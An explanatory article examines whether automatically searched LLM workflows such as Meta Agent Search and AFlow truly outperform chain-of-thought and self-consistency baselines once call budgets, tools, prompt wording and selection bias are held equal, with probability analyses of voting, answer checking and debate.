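# Automatically designed LLM workflows compared with tuned chain-of-thought and self-consistency

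## Workflows, simple baselines and what a fair comparison holds equal

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often get better answers by calling the model several times on the same question and combining the results. A workflow is a program that calls a language model one or more times, possibly with tools such as a code interpreter, to complete a task. People designed the early workflows by hand, but since 2024 researchers have also used language models to design them.

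*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) presented Meta Agent Search, in which a model programs new workflows while consulting an archive of earlier ones. *AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presented AFlow, which explores a tree of workflow variants. Both papers report large gains over hand-built methods. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the best workflow from Meta Agent Search answered 53.4% of questions correctly, compared with 28.2% for self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes a vote. AFlow averaged 80.3 points over six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency.

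It is less clear that the workflow designs caused these gains. A searched workflow often has a code interpreter, a prompt that fits the scoring rule, or more model calls than its rival, and a simple method could have all of these too. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that published comparisons rarely control for the number of calls, total cost, retries or the number of sampled answers.

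### A small workflow

The following workflow writes a Python function. It is a simplified version of an example that Zhang and colleagues print.

```
solve(problem):
    candidates = []
    repeat 3 times:
        add model("Write a function for this problem", problem) to candidates
    best = model("Pick the most consistent solution", problem, candidates)
    repeat up to 3 times:
        errors = run best on the public tests
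        if there are no errors: return best
        best = model("Fix this function", problem, best, errors)
    return best
```

Three LLM calls write candidate functions and a fourth picks one. The program then runs the chosen function on tests, and each failure triggers another call, so one problem takes between four and seven calls. The steps for picking and testing are operators, which are ready-made parts that a search can put into a workflow without writing them from scratch. If the calls had separate roles, such as programmer and critic, and exchanged messages, most authors would call the same kind of program a multi-agent system.

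### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used an arithmetic prompt with eight solved problems, each showing its intermediate steps, and the model solved a new problem in the same manner. Two of their controls suggest that the improvement comes from writing the steps before the answer. Models that wrote only a row of dots before the answer, or wrote their reasoning after it, did about as well as models that answered directly. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit the reasoning without worked examples.

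Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. One early slip then settles the answer. Self-consistency (CoT-SC), which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaces the single chain with a vote:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought, as before.
2. Sample N complete responses independently.
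3. Extract the final answer from each response and return the most common one.

If the extracted answers are $a_1, \dots, a_N$, self-consistency returns $\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. Many different chains can end in the same answer, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that reach it. Suppose the greedy chain ends in 26, but chains ending in 18 together have 40% of the probability and no other answer has as much. Greedy decoding returns 26, while a vote over enough sampled chains will almost always return 18.

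The vote needs chains that differ, so the sampling temperature must be above zero. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and as T approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 1. At zero, N samples are N copies of one chain (apart from small numerical differences in how providers run their models), and the vote costs N times as much for the same answer. According to *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), lower temperatures raise agreement among the answers but narrow the range of reasoning behind them. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical. The setting matters for AFlow because its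 paper sets the temperature to 0 for every answering model but one and mentions no exception for the self-consistency baseline.

Wang, Wei and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% by sampling 40 responses per question and taking a vote on the answers. Their program read each answer from the text after "The answer is". This extraction is part of the method, because "2" and "2.0" split the vote unless the program first converts them to one form. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) adds a normalization step for this reason.

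Counting identical answers works poorly for code and free text, since two correct programs seldom match character for character. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) compare two alternatives. One runs every candidate program on the same inputs, groups the programs whose outputs agree, and returns a member of the largest group. The other, which they propose, puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model which is the most consistent. On BIRD-SQL, a benchmark of database queries, running the code gave 45.6% accuracy and asking the model gave 45.5%. On GSM8K, however, the accuracy of the model's choice fell when the number of responses rose to 16, which Chen and colleagues attribute to weak reading of long prompts and imperfect counting. For prose, a method that takes less compute is to return the response that shares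 the most words with the others. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) includes this method among its baselines.

All of these selection rules work without a known correct answer, but the test step in the example workflow requires one, because a test pairs an input with its correct output.

### Searching for a workflow

Workflow search automatically proposes, scores and revises workflows for a task. Hu and colleagues break it into three parts. The search space is the set of workflows that the search can express. In both Meta Agent Search and AFlow, these workflows are programs, but AFlow fixes the model, temperature and output format and varies mainly the prompts and the code between calls. The search algorithm determines which workflow to try next, and the evaluation function scores each attempt, usually by accuracy.

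The optimizer model writes candidate workflows, which call the executor model to answer questions. In each round of search, the optimizer model reads earlier workflows and their scores, then writes a new workflow. The program runs this workflow on a validation set and records its score. At the end, the researchers run the workflow with the best validation score on a separate test set.

Separating validation questions from test questions guards against luck. Hu and colleagues used 128 validation questions for most of their benchmarks. On a sample of that size, the score of a workflow with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the highest score among 30 candidates will usually overstate that workflow's accuracy. Scoring the selected workflow on new questions removes this bias, but only if nobody has used those questions to choose among the candidates.

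The search cost is the one-off expense of finding a workflow. AFlow runs for up to 20 rounds and tests each new workflow five times on its validation questions, so a search can make up to 100 passes over them, in addition to the optimizer model's calls. The inference budget is the number of calls, tokens or dollars a method uses to answer each question.

### What differs besides the design

A workflow found by search and its baseline can differ in at least six ways that have little to do with how the calls are arranged. A fair comparison holds all of them equal or varies them one at a time.

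- Calls and tokens per question. On ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, the best workflow that Hu and colleagues found can make 41 model calls on a single puzzle: five first attempts, twenty rounds of criticism, fifteen revisions and a final decision. A plain chain-of-thought answer takes one.
- Tools and test feedback. The workflow that AFlow found for competition mathematics runs Python code, while a chain-of-thought baseline does its arithmetic in prose. Feedback from tests is a bigger advantage still, since it carries information about the right answer. AFlow's test operator uses a benchmark's public tests, and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems that has none, it uses the first test case of each problem.
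- Answer format. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, gives credit by word overlap (the F1 score). If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", the reply "It was Marie Curie" earns 0.67 instead of 1, although it is just as correct. AFlow's best HotpotQA workflow ends with a call that strips the answer to a bare name or phrase, and Zhang and colleagues themselves name formatting as a factor in the score. One more line in a baseline's prompt might do the same.
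- Prompt wording. The example of chain-of-thought in Hu and colleagues' framework reads "Please think step by step and then solve the task." One prompt in AFlow's mathematics workflow is a list of eight requirements, down to how to mark the final answer. Wording has mattered from the start: when three of the authors of the original chain-of-thought paper each wrote the reasoning for the same examples, the scores varied, though every version beat direct answering.
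- The strength of the model that wrote the prompts. In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o designed the workflows and the weaker GPT-3.5 carried them out. AFlow paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with executor models that included GPT-4o-mini. Part of any gain may therefore be advice from a better model, which a baseline prompt could also contain. Jwalapuram and colleagues removed this difference when they reran Meta Agent Search, by using one model in both roles.
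- The number of candidates tried. AFlow keeps the best of up to 20 workflows, and Meta Agent Search the best of 25 or 30. The baseline is typically one prompt that nobody revised.

A tuned baseline remedies the last of these problems. It is a simple method whose prompt, sample count, temperature and answer format the researchers chose using the same validation questions as the workflow search, ideally with as many attempts.

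### Matching the budget

Self-consistency samples N chain-of-thought answers, so adjusting N can bring its cost close to a workflow's. A budget-matched baseline uses the largest N whose total cost is no more than that of one workflow run. If every answer costs the same, N is the cost of that run divided by the cost of one answer, rounded down.

The result of a comparison depends on the unit used to measure the budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) defines three units. The first is the number of queries, with each sampled response counting as one. The second is the number of input and output tokens, $t = n_I + n_O$. The third is the cost in money, $c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the provider's prices for input and output tokens. When a program requests several samples from one prompt, the input tokens count only once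 toward the token total and the cost.

Suppose the coding workflow above runs on a problem that takes 500 tokens to state, each solution takes 300 tokens, and the chosen function fails its tests once before the first repair succeeds. The selection call reads the problem and three solutions and writes 100 tokens. The repair call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300. In total, the workflow makes five calls and uses 3,900 input tokens and 1,300 output tokens. We assume that an output token costs four times as much as an input token, and we measure cost in units of the price of one input token.

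| Unit | Workflow, every prompt billed | N | Workflow, identical prompts billed once | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens | 5,200 | 6 | 4,200 | 12 |
| Money | 9,100 | 5 | 8,100 | 6 |

One workflow run is therefore equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 12 votes, depending on how the budget is counted. The gap widens with long documents, because most of the tokens are input and sharing it saves the most. The budget should also include selection. If the baseline uses a model call to choose among its programs, N in the token row falls from 6 to 4 when the provider bills every prompt. Running the programs and comparing their outputs uses no tokens, but it gives the baseline a tool.

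Wang, Jain and colleagues prefer tokens as the most complete measure. Calls are easy to count in advance, but a one-letter verdict counts the same as a page of reasoning. Price is a less stable measure because it changes over time. The table also leaves out running time. The N samples can run in parallel, whereas a repair can't start until something has failed. Because workflows branch, the compute they use also varies by question, so researchers must either match the average or cap the compute for each question.

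Matching costs does not always favour the baseline. Zhang and colleagues report dollar costs for the test set of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor model. Chain-of-thought cost $0.0277, self-consistency with five answers $0.1794, and AFlow's workflow $0.0513. Under the dollar rule, N is 0.0513 / 0.0277 = 1.85, which rounds down to one answer. A second answer would not help much, since two votes can only agree or tie. The workflow scored 94.7%, while self-consistency scored 91.6% at three and a half times the workflow's cost. A larger inference budget therefore cannot explain the workflow's higher score, though test feedback or prompt wording might.

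A fair comparison needs to report the cost of search separately from the cost of running the workflow. Jwalapuram and colleagues include search and validation in their dollar figures. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they report $274.60 for AFlow with OpenAI's GPT-5 and $7.24 for one chain-of-thought pass. At that ratio, the baseline could use 37 votes per question for the same money, but part of AFlow's total is a one-time expense.

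### Reasoning models

The 2024 papers mostly tested models that reason at length only when a prompt tells them to. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5, are trained to reason before they answer, so "think step by step" is close to redundant, and a chain-of-thought baseline is little more than the question itself. A single call may use thousands of reasoning tokens, so matching the number of calls is a poor way to match compute, and any token count has to include the reasoning tokens.

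Many such models also let the user set how much effort the model spends, so a baseline can use a larger budget on one longer chain instead of on more votes. A tuned baseline would try both. Jwalapuram and colleagues held the effort setting at medium throughout, which keeps their comparison even but doesn't test the effect of spending more on a single chain.

The gain from voting over a single answer seems to depend on the task. In the paper's tests of GPT-5, five votes raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy only from 87.14% to 87.35% and cost more than six times as much. On SWE-Bench Lite, where the model must repair real software projects, the reported scores are 43.91% for one answer and 57.09% for five votes. This larger gain is hard to interpret because something besides the vote probably changed. The paper gives the best score from several implementations of each baseline, and the five-vote entry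 cost 19 times as much as the single answer, whereas five repetitions of one prompt should cost about five times as much.

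## What voting and picking the best of many can produce by themselves

The gain from extra votes depends on how a model's answers to each question are distributed, and it can be calculated with elementary probability. Similar calculations apply to a workflow that can test its answers and to a search that keeps the best of many candidates. These calculations estimate the gain a workflow could show without being better designed.

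### Voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples N, a majority vote is right with probability

$$P_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If each sample is independently right with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote over three samples is right with probability 0.648 (0.216 that all three are right plus 0.432 that exactly two are). Five votes give 0.683, 25 give 0.846 and 101 give about 0.98. When p is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy, so with p = 0.4, five votes reduce it to 0.317. Wang, Jain and colleagues model each benchmark question this way and note that, as votes are added, accuracy approaches 0 or 1 quickly when p is close to 0 or 1 but slowly when p is near 0.5.

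With more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any other. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with 20% of the samples can win if the wrong answers all differ from one another, so the two-answer case is the worst. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the vote's accuracy approaches 1 as the number of samples, N, grows, provided the right answer is the most likely of K options. Their bound applies once N exceeds K/Δ², where Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 samples, though a separate result covers smaller numbers.

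### Where voting levels off

Given enough samples, the vote on each question settles on the model's most common answer. The benchmark score therefore settles at the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Single-sample accuracy doesn't determine this share. Here are three imaginary benchmarks on which one sample scores 60%:

- The model has p = 0.6 on every question. Voting approaches 100%.
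- The model is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting stays at 60%.
- The model has p = 0.8 on 60% of the questions and p = 0.3 on the rest, with two possible answers to each. Five votes score 63.0%, but with many more votes the score sinks back to 60%.

The last score rises and then falls because the easy questions are further from one half and settle sooner. After that, additional votes mostly make the hard questions worse. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, saw such curves when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions. For a mixture like this one, with a share α of easy questions at p₁ and the others at p₂, they put the best number of calls at

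$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

For the example this is 5.96, and the exact scores for five and seven votes are practically tied.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated the level for 11 models, using at least 80 answers per question. The table shows three of these models. AIME 2025 has 30 competition problems for high-school students, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems.

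| Model | AIME 2025, one sample → limit | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

If a workflow raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74% to 85% on AIME 2025, voting alone could account for the gain. Voting could not explain a score well above 90%. To rule out voting, the workflow has to beat the highest point of the voting curve, which can be slightly above the limit the curve approaches as votes are added. Even then, the arrangement of the calls need not be the cause, because the limit applies to one model with one prompt, and a better prompt moves it by changing which answer is most common.

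Voting can improve accuracy only slightly on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to every GPQA-Diamond question from two small models. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many others, as voting lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

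Mixing models in one vote can raise the limit, but only to the extent that their errors differ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a two-answer case in which each model has accuracy a and a shared factor with correlation ρ drives the errors. As more models join, the vote's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 0.7, accuracy levels off at 77% if ρ = 0.5 and stays at 70% if ρ = 1. Komiyama and colleagues combined GPT-OSS-20B with a model whose own limit was about 73%, and the pair reached 93.3% on AIME 2025, one problem more than GPT-OSS-20B solves by itself.

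### Checking answers

A program that can recognise a right answer needs only one right sample. With accuracy p and N samples, a perfect checker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.3 and five samples, this is 0.832, whereas a majority vote between two possible answers reaches 0.163. Voting does best when no two wrong answers match, but even then five votes reach only 0.544 with ties broken at random. Larger votes would eventually succeed in that case, but no number of votes helps when the most common answer is wrong.

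In practice, the gap between producing a right answer and selecting it is large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with voting or reward models (models trained to score answers) rose at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap is narrower for a stronger model and a small sample. Komiyama and colleagues report that with five GPT-OSS-20B answers per AIME 2025 problem, a selector that knows the answers scores 91.0% and voting scores 85.4%.

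Real tests are imperfect. Suppose they pass every right program and also 10% of the wrong ones, and the workflow returns the first program that passes. With p = 0.3, a program that passes is right with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81. The workflow's accuracy is 0.73 with five samples, and more samples can't raise it above 0.81. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work on coding benchmarks in which wrong programs that passed the tests limited the accuracy of resampling, and the best number of attempts was often small.

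A workflow that runs tests therefore has an advantage over self-consistency that increasing N may never make up for. A simple baseline for such a workflow is a loop that samples programs and returns the first one that passes the same tests. If the workflow does no better than this loop, its advantage over self-consistency came from the tests.

### Keeping the best of many candidates

We can also estimate how much luck raises the best of many validation scores. Suppose a search produces 30 workflows that all have a true accuracy of 65% and scores each one on 128 validation questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/128), or about 4.2 percentage points. The largest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best score should therefore be about 73.6%, which is 8.6 points too high, even though the workflow that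 gets it is no better than the others. This excess grows slowly with the number of workflows, from 6.5 points for 10 to 10.6 for 100, and using four times as many questions halves it.

These figures assume independent errors, but the candidates all answer the same questions. A sample with many hard questions lowers all 30 scores together, so only the part of the error that differs between candidates can put one ahead. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' correctness on the same question, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best score is then about 71% for ρ = 0.5 and 69% for ρ = 0.8. Running every candidate several times, as AFlow does, reduces the excess further by averaging out randomness in the model's outputs, but a workflow can still lead because the validation questions happen to suit it.

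On fresh questions, the winner's expected score is 65% again, because its luck on the validation set does not carry over. A score on 800 fresh questions still has a standard error of 1.7 points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. Choosing the winner on the test set brings the bias back, which the next section discusses for Meta Agent Search.

Bahuguna's data contain an example of this bias. For each GPQA-Diamond question, Bahuguna used the answer key to find the number of votes, from 1 to 32, that scored best. Choosing this number on one half of the samples and scoring it on the other half lowered the result by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 points for Llama-3-8B.

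Selection can produce a real gain too. Suppose the true accuracies of the 30 workflows vary around 65% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are again independent. The best validation score is then about 75.6% on average. Roughly a third of that lead is real, 3²/(3² + 4.2²), so the chosen workflow has a true accuracy of about 68.6%. This gain of 3.6 points would hold on a fresh test set, but it does not require an intelligent search. Thirty random rewordings of a chain-of-thought prompt would produce the same gain if their accuracies varied as widely.

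### When exchange between calls beats independent samples

Many workflows are built around calls that take other calls' output as input, which voting, testing and selection leave out. Most of the theory concerns debate, in which several agents (model calls with their own running context) answer a question, read one another's answers, answer again for some number of rounds, and then vote.

Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer the agent reads adds one to that answer's weight. For example, an agent might have weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly with probability 0.6. If it reads one answer from an equally reliable peer, that probability becomes 7/11 if the peer was right and 6/11 if the peer was wrong. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. Choi and colleagues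 prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers the agent reads. Under this condition, debate moves individual agents' beliefs in both directions but does not make the agents more accurate on average.

In experiments with five agents, a plain vote on the initial answers scored higher on average than the best debate variant, even though debate used more model calls. Over seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best debate variant 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%.

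The theorem assumes that agents only count answers. An agent that can tell a sound argument from a bad one breaks the symmetry. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the theorem with a 2025 model by a different group, also led by an author named Hu. In that model, each response is evidence about an underlying concept, and one response that fits the true concept much better than any other can pull the rest towards it. Under some further conditions, debate then beats the initial vote. Yoa and colleagues consider the two results compatible because they describe different regimes. Which regime applies to language models depends on whether they can recognise a right answer when they read one, and neither proof can establish that.

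Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact account of what has to happen. Let V be the share of questions on which the initial vote is right, H the share on which somebody proposes the right answer but the vote misses it, and M the share on which nobody proposes it. The gain of debate over voting is

$$G = H R + M I - V L,$$

where R is the rate at which debate recovers the outvoted answers, I the rate at which it finds answers that nobody had proposed, and L the rate at which it spoils right votes. If V = 0.70, H = M = 0.15, R = 0.4 and I = L = 0.05, debate gains 3.3 points. If L is 0.10 instead, the gain disappears. The better the initial vote, the more there is to spoil and the less to recover.

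Zhao and colleagues show that the right answer gains ground only if its share of the new evidence exceeds the share of belief it already has. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) similarly proves that debate drifts towards the truth if agents weight answers by a confidence that rises with correctness, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a comparable drift from critiques that favour the right answer. Such confidence isn't always available. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen answer letter over the alternatives. Strong preferences were somewhat more common among right answers across questions, but there was no detectable difference within a single question, which is where a debate has to choose.

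Zhao and colleagues also tested debate against 20 votes at a matched budget. With Qwen3-4B, plain debate averaged 74.8% across eight question sets, and voting averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

Separate theoretical work examines which tasks a group of calls can solve at all. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One task is parity, which means deciding whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If each of N agents holds one bit and pairs of agents repeatedly combine their results, the group finishes in about log N steps. If the agents vote instead, and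 each sees the whole string but can write only about log N tokens, the number of agents needed grows almost exponentially with N. This lower bound applies to voting schemes that never make an error. In tests with Llama models, the pairwise method also beat voting on parity, and its lead grew with string length.

However, the group saves only time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a single agent can simulate any such group by doing the agents' work in turn, with the same total computation up to a constant factor. One chain of thought about as long as the string is enough to compute its parity. On tasks with many dependent steps, one long chain is therefore a stronger baseline for a workflow than a vote over short chains. The section on equal budgets covers a related argument for single agents, from information theory.

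## A model that programs new agents: the evidence from Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues call each workflow an agent and the optimizer model the meta agent. They tested Meta Agent Search on five benchmarks and report large gains on two and small or uncertain gains on the other three. The workflow designs may explain only part of the large gains, because the baselines scored unusually low and some of the workflows made many more model calls.

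### The search loop

The optimizer model does not write everything from scratch. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python that sends prompts to the executor model and reads its replies. The optimizer model adds one function, which takes a question and returns an answer. This function can contain anything Python allows, including loops, conditions and any number of model calls. A search has five steps, of which the last four repeat:

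1. Put the hand-built baselines into the archive as code. ARC has five of them and the other benchmarks have seven.
2. Ask the optimizer model for a new workflow. Its prompt contains the framework, a description of the benchmark with a sample question, examples of common coding mistakes and the whole archive. The prompt asks for a high score and for novelty, and it encourages borrowing from academic papers.
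3. Have the same model reflect on its proposal twice. In the first round it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is not new enough, and looks for bugs and improvements. In the second round it checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
4. Run the workflow on the validation questions. If the program crashes, the optimizer model reads the error message and rewrites the code, up to five times.
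5. Add the workflow and its score to the archive.

Workflows with low scores stay in the archive too. The optimizer model receives each workflow's overall score, but not which questions the workflow got wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could give the optimizer detailed logs. A later section examines whether the archive helps the search.

### Set-up and results

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o designed the workflows, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo (release 0125) ran both the workflows and the baselines. The five benchmarks include DROP, whose questions about a passage require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For DROP, MGSM and MMLU, Hu and colleagues sampled 128 validation questions and 800 test questions and ran each workflow once. GPQA-Diamond is smaller, so they used 32 validation questions and 166 test questions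 and ran each workflow five times.

The ARC experiment used only 20 validation puzzles and 60 test puzzles, again with five runs. The puzzles all came from the easy public set and had grids of at most 5 by 5 cells. The executor model had to write a program that transforms the grid, and the framework included a tool for running the program on each puzzle's worked examples. The search lasted 25 rounds on ARC and 30 on the other benchmarks. One search and its evaluation cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on each of the others, mostly for GPT-3.5 calls.

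The table gives test scores, measured by F1 for word overlap on DROP and by percent accuracy on the other benchmarks. OPRO optimizes prompts automatically by having a language model repeatedly rewrite an instruction based on earlier versions' scores.

| Benchmark | CoT | CoT-SC, N = 5 | Best hand-built method | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 | 64.4 | 65.8 (Role Assignment) | 69.1 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
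| MGSM | 28.0 | 28.2 | 39.0 (LLM Debate) | 30.6 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 65.9 (CoT-SC) | 67.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.6 (Self-Refine) | 32.9 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
| ARC | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 (CoT-SC) | not run | 13.7 ± 3.9 |

In Role Assignment, the model picks an expert role from a list and then answers in that role. In Self-Refine, a critic call comments on the answer and another call revises it, until the critic accepts the answer or five revisions have been made.

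The margins are 95% confidence intervals. If two methods have independent errors, the margin on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about 4.5 points for both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The leads over the best hand-built method are smaller, at 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA-Diamond. On ARC, the lead of 5.7 points slightly exceeds the margin of 5.0. All the methods answered the same questions, which usually makes the margin on a difference smaller than this calculation gives.

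Other features of the data make the margins too narrow. The margins on ARC and GPQA-Diamond match what 300 and 830 independent questions would give, but the tests used 60 puzzles and 166 questions, each counted five times, and repeated runs of one puzzle carry less information than runs of different puzzles. MGSM has only 250 distinct problems, each in several languages, so its 800 test questions include repeats. The DROP margin is also surprisingly small, because most DROP answers earn either nothing or full marks, and 800 scores of that kind would give a margin of nearly 3 points. The leads on DROP and MGSM, about 14 points each over the best hand-built method, are large enough to remain clear with wider margins.

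Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are small because GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions. A review on the blog emptysqua.re gives the example of an MMLU question that asks for the name of a W-shaped constellation. If a model hasn't learned that the answer is Cassiopeia and can't search the web, combining several calls to it won't help much. On GPQA-Diamond, the best workflow scores less than 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

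The OPRO column shows how much changing the prompt wording can help without searching over workflows. OPRO's gain over chain-of-thought was about a third of Meta Agent Search's on DROP but only a tenth on MGSM. On MMLU and GPQA-Diamond it was half or more, though differences there are within the noise. Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence for searching over code instead of prompts. The MGSM result is their strongest support, provided the framework didn't cause the low baseline there.

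### How many calls the workflows make

The printed code of three searched workflows allows an exact count of their calls.

| Workflow | Origin | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | hand-built | 1 |
| CoT-SC, N = 5 | hand-built | 5, or 6 if a model call picks the answer |
| Self-Refine | hand-built | 2 to 11 |
| Verified Multimodal Agent | search on MGSM | 3 |
| Multi-Step Peer Review Agent | search on GPQA-Diamond | 21 |
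| Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent | search on ARC | 6 to 41 |

In the peer-review workflow, four calls with different expert roles answer the question. Three critics review each answer, the four experts revise their answers, and a final call decides the answer, which makes 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls. The later calls are longer than a chain-of-thought call because each revision prompt includes the question, the first answer and three reviews. A fair comparison would give self-consistency 21 samples if matched by calls, and probably more if matched by tokens.

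Not every searched workflow needs many model calls. The Verified Multimodal Agent uses three to create a visual representation of a mathematics problem, check it and answer. Hu and colleagues don't report its score. They also don't print the winning workflows for DROP or MGSM, so the paper doesn't show how many calls were behind its two largest gains.

A larger vote would probably not have closed those gaps in the same framework. Going from one sample to five added only 0.2 points on both DROP and MGSM. Voting can still improve after five samples, but after such a small gain, more samples are unlikely to raise the score from 28% to 53%. The extra calls may have helped in another way, such as by giving the model more room to reason before answering.

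The ARC workflow first writes five programs and drops any that solve none of the worked examples. Each remaining program gets one piece of "human-like" feedback, one review each from experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity, and then three revisions. The last call reads the best three programs and writes the final one. If k programs remain, the workflow makes 6 + 7k calls, or 41 if all five remain.

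ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so efficient or readable code earns no credit, according to a review on emptysqua.re. The review recommends a test that removes the experts one at a time. The printed code gives another reason to doubt the experts' value. Before each revision, it splits all the feedback into single words, puts them into a Python set to remove repeats, and joins them again. A Python set has no fixed order, so the revision call receives distinct words in arbitrary order instead of sentences. Even the report from running the candidate program on the worked examples goes through this step.

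The reviews make up nearly half of the 41 calls, but they can pass on little more than vocabulary. Even without them, the workflow writes up to 20 programs before its final decision and uses the worked examples to filter and rank them. CoT-SC writes five, and Hu and colleagues say it chooses among them by a vote or a model call, without mentioning the examples. The resampling loop from the previous section would be a closer baseline, with 20 or more programs checked against the same examples. If the workflow still beat that baseline, its lead would have to come from revising programs instead of writing new ones.

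### Why the baselines score so low

In these experiments, chain-of-thought prompting scored 28.0% on MGSM and 34.9% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 Turbo can do much better. *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, a page on the benchmark-score site DeepBenchmark, lists 56.3% on MGSM, 70.2 on DROP, 69.8% on MMLU and 30.8% on GPQA. The page names no source for these scores and may refer to a different release of the model, so small differences mean little. The chain-of-thought baseline is within 2 points of the listed score on GPQA, 4 points below it on MMLU and 6 points below it on DROP, but 28 points below it on MGSM.

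The workflow found by the search scored 53.4% on MGSM, slightly below the score listed for the model itself, but a search that started from an empty archive reached 67.5%.

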